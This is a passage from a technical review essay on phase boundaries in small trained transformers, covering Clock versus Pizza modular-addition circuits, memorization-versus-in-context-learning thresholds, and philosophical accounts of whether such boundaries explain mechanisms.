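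In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that the Clock circuit is possible in theory but does not occur naturally. They looked at the inputs to all first-layer neurons that share a frequency, where Clock and Pizza should already differ. Clock adds angles, which would put these inputs on a circle, while Pizza averages, which would spread them over a disc. They found a disc with both constant and ordinary attention, and two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation. The networks they compared included Zhong and colleagues' published Clock and Pizza models. Across hundreds of further networks, the neurons' preferred inputs had almost the same distribution under both kinds of attention.

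This is good evidence against a difference in the first step. However, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared only the two ends of the attention scale, where the typical networks that Zhong and colleagues examined do differ clearly in distance irrelevance. Both findings could be correct if attention strength changes a later step. The second wave that Yip and colleagues found shows how a network can average its inputs and still produce scores close to the Clock formula. Measuring both the disc and the scores at intermediate attention rates would test this.

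### Boundaries at different levels of description

Each way of describing these networks groups them differently:

| Level of description | Where a boundary appears |
|---|---|
| Answers | Nowhere, because all the networks solve the task |
| Number of frequencies | Between one-layer networks without learned embeddings and the rest |
| Inputs to the first neurons | Between adding the embeddings and placing them side by side |
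| Dependence of scores on a − b | At an attention rate that rises with width |
| Particular frequencies used | Between seeds, even under identical conditions |

McCracken and colleagues found a boundary in the number of frequencies a network uses. One-layer networks without attention or learned embeddings use every available frequency (29 for a modulus of 59). Adding learned embeddings or a second layer reduces this to a handful. McCracken and colleagues' universal scheme removes the boundary between Clock and Pizza, but they do not know why the boundary in the number of frequencies exists.

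McCracken and colleagues relate the disagreement to the neuroscientist David Marr's levels of analysis, which distinguish the problem a system solves, the algorithm it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the algorithm. Whether the line that Zhong and colleagues drew separates two mechanisms depends on which of these levels counts as the mechanism.

The choice of level also depends on what a researcher wants to predict. A researcher can estimate how many frequencies a larger modulus needs without knowing whether the network uses Clock or Pizza, but that distinction matters for predicting which sums fail when the network is damaged. When Zhong and colleagues left only one circle in a typical network of each type, the Pizza network's accuracy fell to zero at certain differences between the inputs, while the Clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference.

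## Task diversity and in-context learning

Clock and Pizza networks both solve their training task. Research on in-context learning has mapped a different kind of boundary, between networks that can solve new tasks from examples in the input and networks that can only recognize tasks they were trained on.

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on linear regression and varied K, the number of distinct training tasks. Each task was a hidden list of coefficients. The network saw example lists of numbers, each paired with the sum of its numbers multiplied by their coefficients, plus noise, and had to predict the sum for a new list. Below a threshold in K, the networks behaved as if the K training tasks were the only ones possible. Above it, their predictions approached those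 of ridge regression, a standard statistical method that works for any coefficients.

This is puzzling because memorizing has the lower training loss at every K. A learner that knows exactly which tasks can occur needs fewer examples to tell which one it is facing. One explanation for the threshold is that a network only has the capacity to store a certain number of tasks. Another is that memorizing takes longer as K grows, until the circuit for in-context learning forms first. If capacity sets the threshold, a network just above it cannot store all its training tasks, whereas if speed sets it, the network could store them but learned the general method before it had done so. In Varma and colleagues' theory of grokking, by contrast, the more efficient circuit eventually replaces the faster one.

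### Remembering a label or copying it

In *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) designed a task that separates the two methods. They generated K items, each a list of 63 random numbers, and gave each item a random label of +1 or −1. Each input consists of 100 labelled items drawn from the K, followed by one of those 100 repeated without its label. The network has to supply the missing label, which it can either remember from training or copy from the labelled item earlier in the input.

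They tested copying on new items, whose labels the network could not have memorized, and memory on training items, with the labelled copy left out of the input. The network had one attention layer followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a stack of ordinary neuron layers that processes one position at a time. Networks memorized the labels and failed on new items when K was well below 10,000, and copied without memorizing when K was well above it. Near the threshold, networks trained from different seeds either copied almost perfectly or could not copy at all, with few in between.

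The full transformer is too complicated to solve on paper, so Nguyen and Reddy also built a minimal model. Its score for the unlabelled item x is

φ(x) + w · Σⱼ aⱼℓⱼ

and a positive score means a label of +1. The first term comes from an MLP that receives only x and can therefore only remember its label. The second term comes from attention. Here ℓⱼ is the label of the j-th item in the input, and aⱼ is the share of attention that this item gets, which is proportional to exp(β·xⱼ·x).

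Two adjustable numbers, β and w, describe the whole attention part. β sets how strongly attention favours items similar to x, and w sets how much the labels of those items count towards the answer. If different items have almost no similarity to each other, the labelled copy of x gets 1% of the attention at β = 0, 60% at β = 5 and 99.6% at β = 10. The network can copy when both β and w are large.

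Nguyen and Reddy assumed this form rather than deriving it from the transformer. In their minimal model, memory and attention have separate weights, and their scores are added. The model reproduced the sharp threshold and the sudden onset of copying, but the more important test is whether its predictions hold in the transformer.

### How memorization removes the gradient

Training starts with β and w close to zero. In this region, gradient descent changes them according to

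dw/dt = (c₁/N) · (e^β − c₂w)

dβ/dt = (c₁/N) · w · e^β

where N is the number of labelled items in the input. The quantity c₁ is the average probability that the MLP assigns to the wrong label. It starts at 1/2, when the MLP is guessing, and falls towards 0 as the MLP memorizes. The other quantity, c₂, also depends on the MLP's scores and stays between 0 and 1.

At β = 0 and w = 0, the first equation makes w increase slowly. Attention is spread evenly at this point, and the average over all labels is slightly informative. If 55 of the 100 labels are +1, the missing label is +1 with a probability of 55%, so following the majority helps a little. Once w is positive, the second equation makes β grow. The larger e^β then makes both w and β grow faster, and copying appears abruptly after a long period with little visible change.

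Both rates are proportional to c₁. Each training example changes the weights only to the extent that the network still gets it wrong, so examples the MLP has memorized no longer train the attention part. When c₁ has fallen from 0.5 to 0.05, attention learns at roughly a tenth of its original speed. If the MLP memorizes everything before β and w have grown, the gradient vanishes and the network never learns to copy. Early in training, the attention part hardly affects the MLP's learning, because it changes the loss by an amount of order 1/N.

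The race can be timed with a clock that runs at normal speed while the MLP is guessing and slows down as it memorizes. The clock reading after training time t is twice the accumulated c₁, or

I_K(t) = 2∫c₁ dt

Copying appears when the clock reaches about N·√(2π)·e^(−β₀), where β₀ is the initial value of β. For N = 100 and β₀ = 0, this threshold is 251, in units the theory does not specify. If the clock stops below the threshold, copying never appears.

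The same condition applies to the capacity explanation, which holds only if the clock's final reading is infinite. An MLP that cannot store all K labels keeps making errors, so c₁ stays above zero, the clock never stops and copying eventually appears. Nguyen and Reddy therefore trained the MLP alone on between 500 and 50,000 items. Throughout this range, c₁ fell fast enough for the final reading to be finite, and the final reading grew roughly as K^0.7. The finite reading is partly an extrapolation, since no experiment runs forever, but the MLP could still memorize its labels almost perfectly at the threshold of about 10,000 items, which is direct evidence against a capacity limit there.

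### Predictions that separate the two explanations

If the time to memorize is proportional to K^0.7 and the time to learn to copy is proportional to N, the threshold should grow as N^(1/0.7), or N^1.43. Doubling the input length would then multiply the threshold by 2.7. If the threshold instead came from a capacity limit in the MLP, it would not change, since the MLP would have the same K labels to store at any input length. Nguyen and Reddy varied both N and K in the original transformer and measured an exponent of 1.41. This is their strongest result, because they obtained the 0.7 from separate experiments on memorization alone.

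A second test changed only the mixture of labels. If every input contains exactly 50 labels of each kind, following the majority no longer helps, and the initial push on w disappears. Depending on the starting values, β and w may then move away from the copying solution. The theory therefore predicts that copying will fail more often, even though the labels to memorize are the same. In the experiment, far fewer seeds learned to copy, and the threshold moved to a much higher K, a shift that a fixed storage limit would not explain.

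With K = 9,666 and about 250 seeds, networks either learned to copy early or had still not learned after roughly 450,000 steps. This split also fits the race explanation. The required clock reading depends exponentially on β₀, falling from 306 to 205 as β₀ rises from −0.2 to 0.2. Near the threshold, a seed with a favorable starting value can therefore finish before the clock slows down, while the others never finish. A capacity limit doesn't predict this split, but other theories in which some seeds start ahead by chance might.

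The other confirmed predictions are less useful for choosing between the explanations. The typical time to learn copying grew in proportion to N, with a long tail of slow runs. Nguyen and Reddy measured this with new items at every step, so there was nothing to memorize and no race. The results support their equations for attention but provide little evidence about the threshold.

They accept that capacity may matter in other settings. The frequencies of the items can also delay memorization. If a few items are very common and most are very rare, the rare ones account for most of the loss and the network may never memorize them. This could explain why earlier experiments found that such skewed data favour in-context learning.

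### Four algorithms for Markov chains

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, studied a task in which neither method is as simple as looking up a label. They generated K random Markov chains, processes in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain had ten states and its own table of transition probabilities. A two-layer transformer received sequences of up to 256 states from these chains and had to predict each next state. Park, Lubana and colleagues had already found in 2024 that such networks pass through four phases, depending on K and training time, so training time is one axis of this map.

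The phases differ in whether the network memorizes chains and in which statistics it uses. Suppose the sequence so far is ABABABA. A network that counts only single states would predict A with a probability of about 57%. A network that counts pairs would predict B, because B has followed every earlier A. Both methods work for any chain. The memorizing methods use the same statistics to identify which of the K training chains produced the sequence, then predict from that chain's stored transition table.

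| Phase | Prediction based on | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| G₁ | Frequencies of single states | First layer spread over the sequence |
| G₂ | Frequencies of pairs | First layer on the previous state, second layer on earlier matches |
| M₁ | A stored chain, identified from single states | First layer spread over the sequence |
| M₂ | A stored chain, identified from pairs | First layer on the previous state, second layer spread over the sequence |

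Gibson and colleagues identified the phases by comparing the network's predictions with the best possible predictions under each method and by measuring attention patterns. The attention measurements changed at the same places as the predictions. Attention to the previous state rose sharply as a network entered either of the pair-based phases. The second layer attended to states that had followed earlier occurrences of the current state, but only in G₂. These measurements cannot distinguish G₁ from M₁, which have the same first-layer attention pattern, so mapping all the phases also requires examining the predictions or the circuits.

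### What the circuits do

Gibson and colleagues traced the circuits by treating the transformer as a graph, with attention layers and MLPs as nodes and the vectors passed between them as edges. They replaced the vector on one edge at a time with its average over many inputs and measured how much the predictions changed. The edges that mattered formed a different sparse circuit in each phase. With minor alterations, networks restricted to these circuits kept much of their performance.

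The G₂ circuit is an induction head, a two-step mechanism that researchers had already found in language models. The first attention layer records at each position the state before it. The second layer attends to positions whose recorded state matches the current state and averages the states at those positions. In the example above, the current state is A and every earlier A was followed by B, so the circuit predicts B.

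In M₂ the first layer also records the previous state, but the rest is different. The first MLP turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector λ, and the second attention layer averages these vectors over the whole sequence:

φₙ = (1/n) · Σᵢ λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ)

The second MLP combines this average with the current state to produce a prediction. Gibson and colleagues call φₙ a task vector, because it indicates which chain the sequence came from. The first MLP has to be nonlinear, since averaging a linear encoding of pairs would leave only the frequencies of single states.

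The best evidence for this description comes from taking the task vector from a sequence generated by one chain and inserting it while the network processed a sequence from another. The network then predicted according to the first chain's transition table. Further analysis suggested that the vector mainly encodes which stored chain is likely, rather than the transition probabilities themselves.

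However, different circuits can produce the same phase. Gibson and colleagues found that a simplified network that can only average pair vectors predicted new chains nearly optimally without an induction head, given a wide enough task vector and enough training chains. When they forced the transformer's second attention layer to spread its attention evenly, which rules out an induction head, the same four phases appeared as long as the network was wide enough. A map based only on predictions would therefore look much the same if a different circuit produced the G₂ region.

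### The race at the first threshold

All networks begin in G₁. If K is below a first threshold, K₁, they move to M₁ and then gradually to M₂. If K is above K₁, they jump from G₁ to G₂. Gibson and colleagues put K₁ at about 94 and attribute the threshold to a race between circuits.

They model the prediction as a mixture, ϑ times the output of one circuit plus 1 − ϑ times the output of the other. Training raises the share of whichever circuit currently predicts better. A circuit's share also scales the gradient that reaches it, so a small early lead can become permanent even if the other circuit would have ended up predicting better. The time the induction head takes to form does not depend on the number of chains K above the threshold, whereas memorizing takes longer as K grows. At K = 94, some of the 64 seeds produced networks that formed an induction head early, and the rest produced networks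 that had not formed one after 50,000 steps.

Gibson and colleagues tested this account with two interventions. In the first, they reduced the gradient for attention to the previous state. This slowed the growth of the induction head without changing what the network could compute, and K₁ roughly doubled. In the second, they gave the second MLP the true identity of the chain. This sped up memorization, and K₁ rose about tenfold. The first intervention is the cleaner test of the race, because the second also removes the work of identifying the chain and so changes the task as well as the speed of memorization.

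Limited capacity is unlikely to explain K₁. Networks trained on several hundred chains eventually memorize them, so a network trained on 95 chains has not reached its capacity.

Gibson and colleagues also explained why the induction head forms so abruptly. They reduced the transformer to a simpler network in which only two attention parameters matter, one for attending to the previous state and one for finding matches. Neither helps much without the other, so the loss is nearly flat where both are zero. Weak regularities in the data give it a slight slope. For example, a random chain is a little more likely than chance to return to the state it was in two steps earlier, so the first layer can slightly reduce the loss by attending to the previous state. When they removed this regularity, the parameter for attending to the previous state grew with the square of training time instead of in proportion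 to it, as the theory predicted. The theory also gave the correct dependence on sequence length in simpler transformers, but it does not cover the more elaborate optimizer and position encoding of the networks on the main map.

### Generalization that fades

Between K₁ and a second, much higher threshold, a network first learns to predict new chains and later loses the ability. Researchers call this transient generalization. The induction head forms first, but it has to estimate the transition probabilities from the sequence alone. A network that has memorized the K training chains only has to identify the right one, which takes a shorter sequence. Memorization can therefore reduce the training loss further, and with enough time the memorizing circuit replaces the induction head and predictions on new chains get worse.

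Two networks with the same K would appear in different phases if one were stopped during the G₂ stage and the other trained for longer. The apparent threshold therefore depends on when training stops, as in the grokking sweeps.

The copying task of Nguyen and Reddy also produced transient generalization, but for a somewhat different reason. Copying already gives the right label every time, so the network has little to gain from memorizing. Memorization slows down greatly once copying works, but it does not stop. As the MLP takes over more of the task, weight decay shrinks the attention part, which the network no longer needs. In the minimal model, w settles where

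w · e^w = c₃/λ

Here λ is the strength of the weight decay on w, and c₃ measures how much the MLP still has to memorize, starting at 1 and falling towards 0. For λ = 0.001, w falls from 5.2 when c₃ is 1 to 1.7 when c₃ is 0.01 and 0.57 when c₃ is 0.001. Without weight decay on w, the ability to copy never fades. Nguyen and Reddy reproduced this fading in the full transformer when they regularized attention more heavily than the MLP. With even stronger weight decay on attention, some networks never learned to copy.

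### The second threshold

Gibson and colleagues expect that above a second threshold K₂, a network stays in G₂ however long training lasts. They could not observe this directly, because the loss was still falling slowly at the end of training, and a network that has not memorized yet might do so later. Instead, they measured how long G₂ lasted at lower values of K, ending it when the training loss fell below the best that any general method can achieve. The duration grew roughly as

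1/(K₂ − K)²

and the fit gave a K₂ of about 7,000. As a check, they estimated what fraction of its chains each network would eventually memorize. This fraction declined as K increased, and a straight line through the results reached zero at about 5,000. The two estimates are reasonably close, although both extrapolate from networks with four seeds per setting.

They attribute K₂ to a limit on what the memorizing circuit can represent. To find the bottleneck, they used the stripped-down network that averages pair vectors and looked for the threshold K at which memorizing stopped giving it an advantage. Adding a layer to the first MLP, which encodes the pairs, had almost no effect on this threshold. Removing a hidden layer from the second MLP, which turns the task vector into predictions, lowered it about tenfold. Widening the task vector raised the threshold roughly exponentially, up to a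 width of about 100, the number of entries in a transition table. The main difficulty therefore seems to be retrieving the right table from the task vector rather than recognizing the chain.

This is good evidence about the simplified network but weaker evidence about the transformer, because nobody changed the size of the transformer's second MLP and showed that K₂ moved accordingly. Gibson and colleagues call the limit only a likely cause. For K₁, by contrast, they altered the proposed cause inside the transformer and saw the boundary shift.

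If they are right, capacity and speed explain different boundaries in the same network. Gibson and colleagues point to a similar pattern in diffusion models, which learn to generate images by removing noise. Recent studies found that these models generalize early in training and memorize training images later, at a time that depends on the size of the dataset. Above a certain dataset size, which depends on the model, even long training doesn't lead to memorization. The resemblance is suggestive, but it concerns the order of events and doesn't show that similar circuits are responsible.

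### A threshold without training dynamics

In *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025) found a threshold by exact calculation, with no race involved. They studied the regression task of Raventós and colleagues with a much simpler network, which has no MLP and computes attention without the usual normalization. After some further simplification, the network's prediction depends linearly on a single table of weights. A formula gives the best weights directly, so the result does not depend on how training reaches them.

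Lu and colleagues measured generalization by the error on new tasks minus the error on training tasks. When inputs are long, training examples are plentiful and the data contain no noise, this gap is 1 − K/d for K below d and zero for K above d, where K is the number of training tasks and d is the number of coefficients in a task. With 50 training tasks and 100 coefficients, the gap is 0.5, which is half the variance of the answers. The gap changes continuously at K = d, but its slope jumps.

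Geometry explains where the threshold falls. Fifty training tasks span at most 50 of the 100 directions. The network learns to ignore the rest, and on average half of a new task lies in the directions it ignores. A set of 100 or more random tasks spans all 100 directions.

Gibson and colleagues reasonably group this theory with the capacity explanations. An ideal memorizer would keep its advantage on the training tasks until K was exponentially large in d. The linear network loses that advantage at K = d because it can learn which directions the tasks occupy, but not which individual tasks occur. This threshold comes from a limit on what the network can express, so making the network train faster or slower would not move the threshold.

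For ordinary transformers, the theory is better evidence about scaling than about mechanism. Lu and colleagues found that the task diversity needed for in-context learning also scaled with d in full nonlinear transformers. But unlike the model in the theory, those networks have MLPs and could memorize individual tasks, so the reason for the scaling may be different. Parts of the derivation also rest on plausible but unproven steps, which Lu and colleagues checked with simulations.

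### A trade-off between fit and complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, predict the switch without looking inside the network. Reddy is also one of the authors, so this is not an outside challenge to the race. They treat training as a choice between two ideal predictors, one that assumes only the K training tasks exist and one that assumes the full range of tasks. The log odds in favour of the memorizing predictor after t training steps are

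γ · t^(1−α) · ΔL(K) − ΔC(K)

ΔL is how much memorizing lowers the training loss, and ΔC is the extra penalty for its complexity. The network's output is a weighted average of the two predictors. At log odds of 0, each predictor has half the weight, and at log odds of 3, the memorizing predictor has 95%.

To estimate complexity, Wurgaft and colleagues compressed the code and data that each predictor needs and took the smallest file size. The memorizing predictor has to include all K tasks, so its file grows with K. Early in training the complexity penalty dominates and the general predictor is favoured. As t grows, the better fit of the memorizing predictor counts for more and can outweigh the penalty, which produces transient generalization. The switch happens at

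t = (ΔC/(γ·ΔL))^(1/(1−α))

If α were 0.5, for instance, doubling the complexity penalty would quadruple the time. More tasks also reduce ΔL, which delays the switch further.

The formula has three fitted constants: α, γ and an exponent β that converts file size into a penalty. Wurgaft and colleagues tested it on regression, on a labelling task modelled on Nguyen and Reddy's, and on a task in which the network estimates the mixture of balls in an urn from a series of draws. With one set of constants for each pairing of network and task, the formula closely matched the networks' predictions across values of K and training time, including combinations left out of the fit. For regression the average R² was 0.97.

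The circuit account is still useful alongside a formula this accurate because the two mostly explain different things. The formula describes which behaviour to expect at a given K and t. It also applies to the urn task, where a one-layer transformer shows transient generalization without ever forming an induction head. Wurgaft and colleagues say that they do not explain how gradient descent carries out the trade-off; it could do so through a race between circuits.

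The circuit account also covers results that the formula leaves out. The formula has no term for the seed, so near a threshold it predicts one intermediate mixture. Nguyen and Reddy instead found two separate groups of networks, those that could copy and those that could not. When Gibson and colleagues slowed the induction head, K₁ doubled, although the loss and file size of each predictor stayed the same. Refitting the formula's constants might accommodate this shift, but the formula would not have predicted it. It also would not have predicted that wider MLPs memorized more, which Wurgaft and colleagues captured by fitting smaller complexity exponents for wider networks. They interpret the smaller exponents as a weaker preference for simplicity, but greater capacity or faster memorization could have the same effect.

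The accounts may conflict about K₂. According to the formula, the time until a network starts to memorize grows faster than K but remains finite as long as memorizing lowers the training loss. A network could then generalize for longer than any practical training run and still eventually memorize. In their urn experiments, Wurgaft and colleagues saw networks drift slowly towards memorization even at high task diversity, whereas Raventós and colleagues claim that more training only brings such networks closer to the general solution. If the limit is representational, the time would instead become infinite at a definite K. Training the Markov chain networks for much longer at, for example, K = 10,000 would help to decide between the two accounts, because even a few memorized chains would be evidence against a hard limit near 7,000.

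## Does a phase boundary explain a mechanism?

In-context learning can be modeled as a race between circuits or as a trade-off between fit and complexity. The two models predict similar phase diagrams, but only the race involves parts of the network. Whether that makes it the better explanation depends on what an explanation has to do, and philosophers of science disagree about that. Their accounts can support different conclusions about the same boundary.

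### What would have happened otherwise

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), James Woodward argues that an explanation must let us work out what would have happened under other conditions. The length of a pendulum explains its period because changing the length would change the period in a known way. Woodward calls such a change an intervention if it sets the supposed cause from outside and affects the outcome only through that cause.

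On this account, a boundary can explain why a network has one mechanism rather than another. Take a network of width 128 on the Clock side of Zhong and colleagues' map. Its attention rate explains why it is there, because a low enough rate would have put it on the Pizza side. Woodward regards an explanation as deeper if it answers more questions about how the outcome would change under different conditions. The map that varies both width and attention rate therefore explains more than the sweep at a single width.

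The explanation covers only what the order parameter measures. The boundary on this map separates networks by how strongly their scores depend on the difference between the two inputs. Attention strength can explain that dependence even if networks on both sides use the same general algorithm. Similarly, many grokking boundaries shift with the training budget. In those maps, weight decay may explain why a network generalized by step 100,000 rather than later, but not why it learned the rule instead of memorizing forever.

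A sweep also falls short of Woodward's ideal if one setting changes two things. With AdamW, for example, a higher learning rate makes the updates to the weights larger and also makes the weights shrink faster. To find out which of these moved a network across a boundary, an experimenter has to lower the weight decay in proportion as the learning rate rises, so that the rate of shrinking stays fixed.

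Most sweeps hold each condition constant throughout a run, so their maps don't show when the condition matters. Barez and colleagues describe forked-run experiments, which can show this. Researchers continue training several times from one saved checkpoint, changing a single factor between the branches. One such study found that poor data early in training caused permanent deficits, but the same data later did not. Near a grokking boundary, researchers could fork a run at different times and raise the weight decay in one branch each time, to see when weight decay determines the outcome.

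### What makes no difference

Fluids made of quite different molecules flow in the same way, and so does a crude computer model in which particles hop between the points of a grid. In *Minimal Model Explanations* (2014), Robert Batterman and Collin Rice argue that this model helps to explain real fluids even though it describes none of them accurately. In their view, a demonstration that the molecular details make no difference explains the flow. It places the model and the fluids in one universality class, a group of systems with the same large-scale behaviour.

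The critical width for superposition nearly meets this standard. Guo, Liu and Gore's theory adds up many small overlaps between features, and the sum has nearly the same spread whichever features overlap. This explains why networks with different arrangements of features should share a boundary, but only approximately, because the interference in trained networks was more skewed than the theory assumed. The shared crossing near 40% of the addition table does not meet the standard, because Bi and colleagues observed that the modulus hardly affects the crossing but did not derive why.

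Marc Lange's reply, *On "Minimal Model Explanations"* (2015), raises two objections, one of which is that explanation has a direction. The height of a flagpole explains the length of its shadow, but the shadow does not explain the height. Sharing a universality class is symmetric, so if a toy network and a language model are in the same class, membership alone cannot show why the toy network explains the language model and not the reverse.

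Lange also argues that the account risks reducing to a view that Batterman and Rice reject, that a model explains its target by sharing the relevant features with it. This seems right for superposition. If the formula for the critical width applies to another network, that is presumably because that network also has many small, nearly independent overlaps. Researchers lose little if the account does reduce to this view, because they can measure the overlaps in the other network to check whether it shares this feature.

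### The demand for parts

David Kaplan and Carl Craver set a stricter condition in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* (2011). They argue that a model explains a phenomenon only to the extent that its variables correspond to parts or activities of the underlying mechanism and its equations correspond to causal relations among them.

One of their examples is itself a phase transition. If people wag both index fingers in parallel and gradually speed up, the fingers abruptly switch to moving in mirror image. The Haken-Kelso-Bunz model reproduces this with one equation:

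dφ/dt = −a·sin φ − 2b·sin 2φ

φ is the lag between the fingers, which is 0° for mirror-image movement and 180° for parallel movement. Parallel movement is stable only while b/a is above 1/4, and b/a falls as the fingers speed up. The model has an order parameter, a control parameter and a correct boundary, but Kaplan and Craver conclude that it describes the switch without explaining it, because a and b do not stand for any muscle or nerve cell.

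Their objection applies to phase diagrams over training conditions. Weight decay and task diversity are not parts of the trained network, and the same boundary can be consistent with several mechanisms. For example, Gibson and colleagues found the same four phases in wide transformers that could not form an induction head.

This settles the matter if the question is how the network works. But in *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Craver also recognizes explanations by earlier causes, which he distinguishes from explanations by parts. Why training produced an induction head is a question about earlier causes, and a control parameter can be part of the answer. Barez and colleagues cite a related argument by Naomi Saphra, that researchers who study only the finished network may be wrong about the function or origin of what they find.

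A phase diagram can also help researchers look for a mechanism's parts. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) calls the contrast between studying mechanisms and studying behaviour misleading at best, because the search for a mechanism typically begins by characterizing a phenomenon. Zhong and colleagues worked this way. They asked what a network does if its attention is constant, which prevents it from using attention to do the multiplication that the Clock algorithm requires. An unexpected symmetry in such a network's gradients led them to the Pizza algorithm.

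A mechanistic explanation has to identify parts, but Craver and Kaplan argue in *Are More Details Better?* (2020) that only details relevant to the phenomenon in question improve it. Jeffares and van der Schaar point out in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) that we already have a complete description of every network. A network's weights and the equations for updating them predict everything it does, yet they give us no general principle. To explain why a network copies labels instead of remembering them, we need to know how fast its attention part learned, but not the value of each weight.

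### Derivations and the maps that test them

On an intermediate view, the boundary itself needs an explanation, a derivation provides it, and the measured map is a test of the derivation. The two-feature model of superposition is the clearest case. Its boundary lies where the loss from interference begins to exceed the loss from leaving a feature out. Both losses follow from what particular weights do to the outputs, so the derivation meets Kaplan and Craver's requirement for a mechanistic explanation. The formula can also be used to answer Woodward's what-if questions, including some about weight decay, which was not on the original map.

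A derivation that compares the best solutions explains a trained network only if training finds the best solution. Chen and colleagues' calculation explains the switch from pentagons to hexagons under Bayesian learning, but it does not apply to networks trained by gradient descent, which did not make that switch.

The forum post *The generalization phase diagram* describes a diagram that plots only how much error a program may make and the size of the smallest program that stays within that limit. The example task is to recognize strings that begin with certain prefixes. There is a single one-letter prefix, many two-letter prefixes and far more three-letter ones, but each group accounts for the same share of inputs. As the permitted error falls, the smallest program has to handle one group after another, and each new group adds more to its size than the last.

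The cause of each change in steepness is clear, because the task was built from these groups. The post also describes how scarce data limits which rules are worth including. A program can always store single training examples, and with D examples, each stored example improves measured accuracy by about 1/D, so a rule that gains less than this for its size is not worth including. This limit resembles the critical dataset size in grokking, but it comes from program size, not weight decay. The diagram shows which program is smallest, so applying it to a network trained by gradient descent would need separate evidence.

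### What the slope of a boundary reveals

A boundary can carry information about the phases on either side of it. In thermodynamics, the Clausius-Clapeyron relation makes this precise. Ice and liquid water have equal free energy everywhere on the melting line, so a small step along the line must change both free energies by the same amount. This determines the slope:

dP/dT = L/(T·ΔV)

P is the pressure, T the absolute temperature, L the heat needed to melt a kilogram of ice, and ΔV the change in volume when it melts. For ice, L is about 334,000 joules, T is 273 kelvin and ΔV is about −0.00009 cubic metres. So the slope is negative, and lowering the melting point by 1 °C takes roughly 130 times atmospheric pressure.

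The relation also works in reverse. From the slope and the heat of melting, a physicist could calculate that a kilogram of ice takes up 0.09 litres more than a kilogram of water, without measuring either volume. But they could not infer from the slope that an open lattice makes ice so bulky, because any substance with the same L, T and ΔV would have the same slope.

Training has an exact counterpart when the boundary lies where two solutions have equal loss. If each solution's loss is an error E plus a penalty a·R, where a is the weight decay and R the size of the weights, the slope of the boundary is

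da/dx = −Δ(dE/dx)/ΔR

Here x is another training condition, such as feature density, and Δ is the difference between the two solutions. Suppose the extra feature is half as important as the first and the density is 0.6. With the fixed weights from the earlier calculation, the antipodal pair's error rises by 0.3 per unit of density, and the error from storing only the first feature rises by 0.167. The pair's R is larger by 1, so the slope is −0.133. A researcher who knew how both errors change with density could use the slope to calculate how much more weight the superposed solution needs.

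Nguyen and Reddy's copying threshold comes closest to this in trained transformers. They used the speed of memorization to predict how the threshold grows with input length, but the calculation also works in reverse. The threshold's measured exponent of 1.41 implies that the memorization clock's final reading grows as the number of items to the power 1/1.41, or 0.71, which agrees with their separate measurements. We can therefore infer from the form of the boundary how much harder memorizing becomes as items are added. As with ice, this information is limited, because any way of storing labels with the same exponent would produce the same boundary.

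The boundary between Clock and Pizza also has a slope, but Zhong and colleagues' explanation of it includes no measured quantity that could replace L or ΔV, so researchers cannot use the slope to calculate anything about the two algorithms.

### Four tests

A derivation may fit one map by luck or because its author adjusted it. Four tests make this less likely:

- **Advance prediction:** theorists predict the boundary before the sweep.
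- **Shift:** the boundary moves as predicted when experimenters change a condition that was not on the map.
- **Internal change:** measurements inside the networks change at the boundary.
- **Direct intervention:** acting on the supposed intermediate cause changes the outcome while the control parameter stays fixed.

Jeffares and van der Schaar show why an internal measurement is not enough by itself. They rounded the parameters of networks in published examples of grokking and double descent, counted the prime numbers, and found that the count closely tracked test performance. They invented this "theory" as a deliberately absurd example of a narrow explanation fitted after the fact. It passes the test of internal change, but there is no reason to expect it to predict a new boundary, or to expect that making more of a network's weights prime would make it generalize.

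Whether a theory came before the measurement matters less if the theory has no adjustable parameters. The formula for two-feature superposition has no fitted constants, so its agreement with the measured phase diagram counts in its favour whichever came first. Ungrokking is a clearer case of advance prediction, although Varma and colleagues predicted only that a boundary would exist, not where it would be.

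A predicted shift is most useful when rival explanations make different predictions about it. Jermyn's tests on stored training examples and the effect of input length on the copying threshold both supported one explanation over another in this way.

The best direct intervention is by Gibson and colleagues, who slowed the growth of the induction head and found that the lower threshold K₁ roughly doubled from 94 chains. A network trained on 150 chains would then be on the memorizing side of the threshold instead of the generalizing side. Tian and colleagues instead changed which sums were in the training half of the table, but not how many. Their result shows which aspect of the data fraction matters, but it does not identify a circuit inside the network.

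| Boundary | Advance prediction | Shift | Internal change | Direct intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition with two features | Yes, except where features are dense | Roughly, with weight decay | Yes, in the weights | Not at this boundary |
| Critical width for superposition | Scaling, not the exact position | Yes, with the number of active features | Yes, in the weights | Not at this boundary |
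| Ungrokking | Existence, not position | Yes, no shift with weight decay | Only indirect evidence | Only in a simulation |
| Grokking by learning rate and weight decay | Slope, approximately | Longer training not tested | Fitted, not measured | Partly |
| Clock and Pizza | Direction only | Width effect explained afterwards | In the scores, but not in the first step | No |
| Copying labels | Exponent, not position | Yes, with input length | Mostly inferred from answers | Indirectly, through the label mixture |
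| First Markov chain threshold, K₁ | No | Direction only | Yes, in attention | Yes |

None of these boundaries clearly passes all four tests. The copying threshold has the best predictions, K₁ has the best interventions, and both support a race between circuits. Combining the two results is reasonable but not conclusive, because the tasks and networks differ. A stronger experiment would measure how quickly each Markov chain circuit forms by itself, calculate K₁ from those rates, and then slow the induction head by a known factor. If the threshold moved by the calculated amount, that would strongly support the race account.

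Under Woodward's definition, an intervention must affect the outcome only through the supposed cause. The weaker cases may not meet this requirement. When Pracher and colleagues pushed networks towards a trained kernel, and when Gibson and colleagues gave the network the identity of each chain, they changed more than the supposed cause, so the outcome could have changed for another reason.

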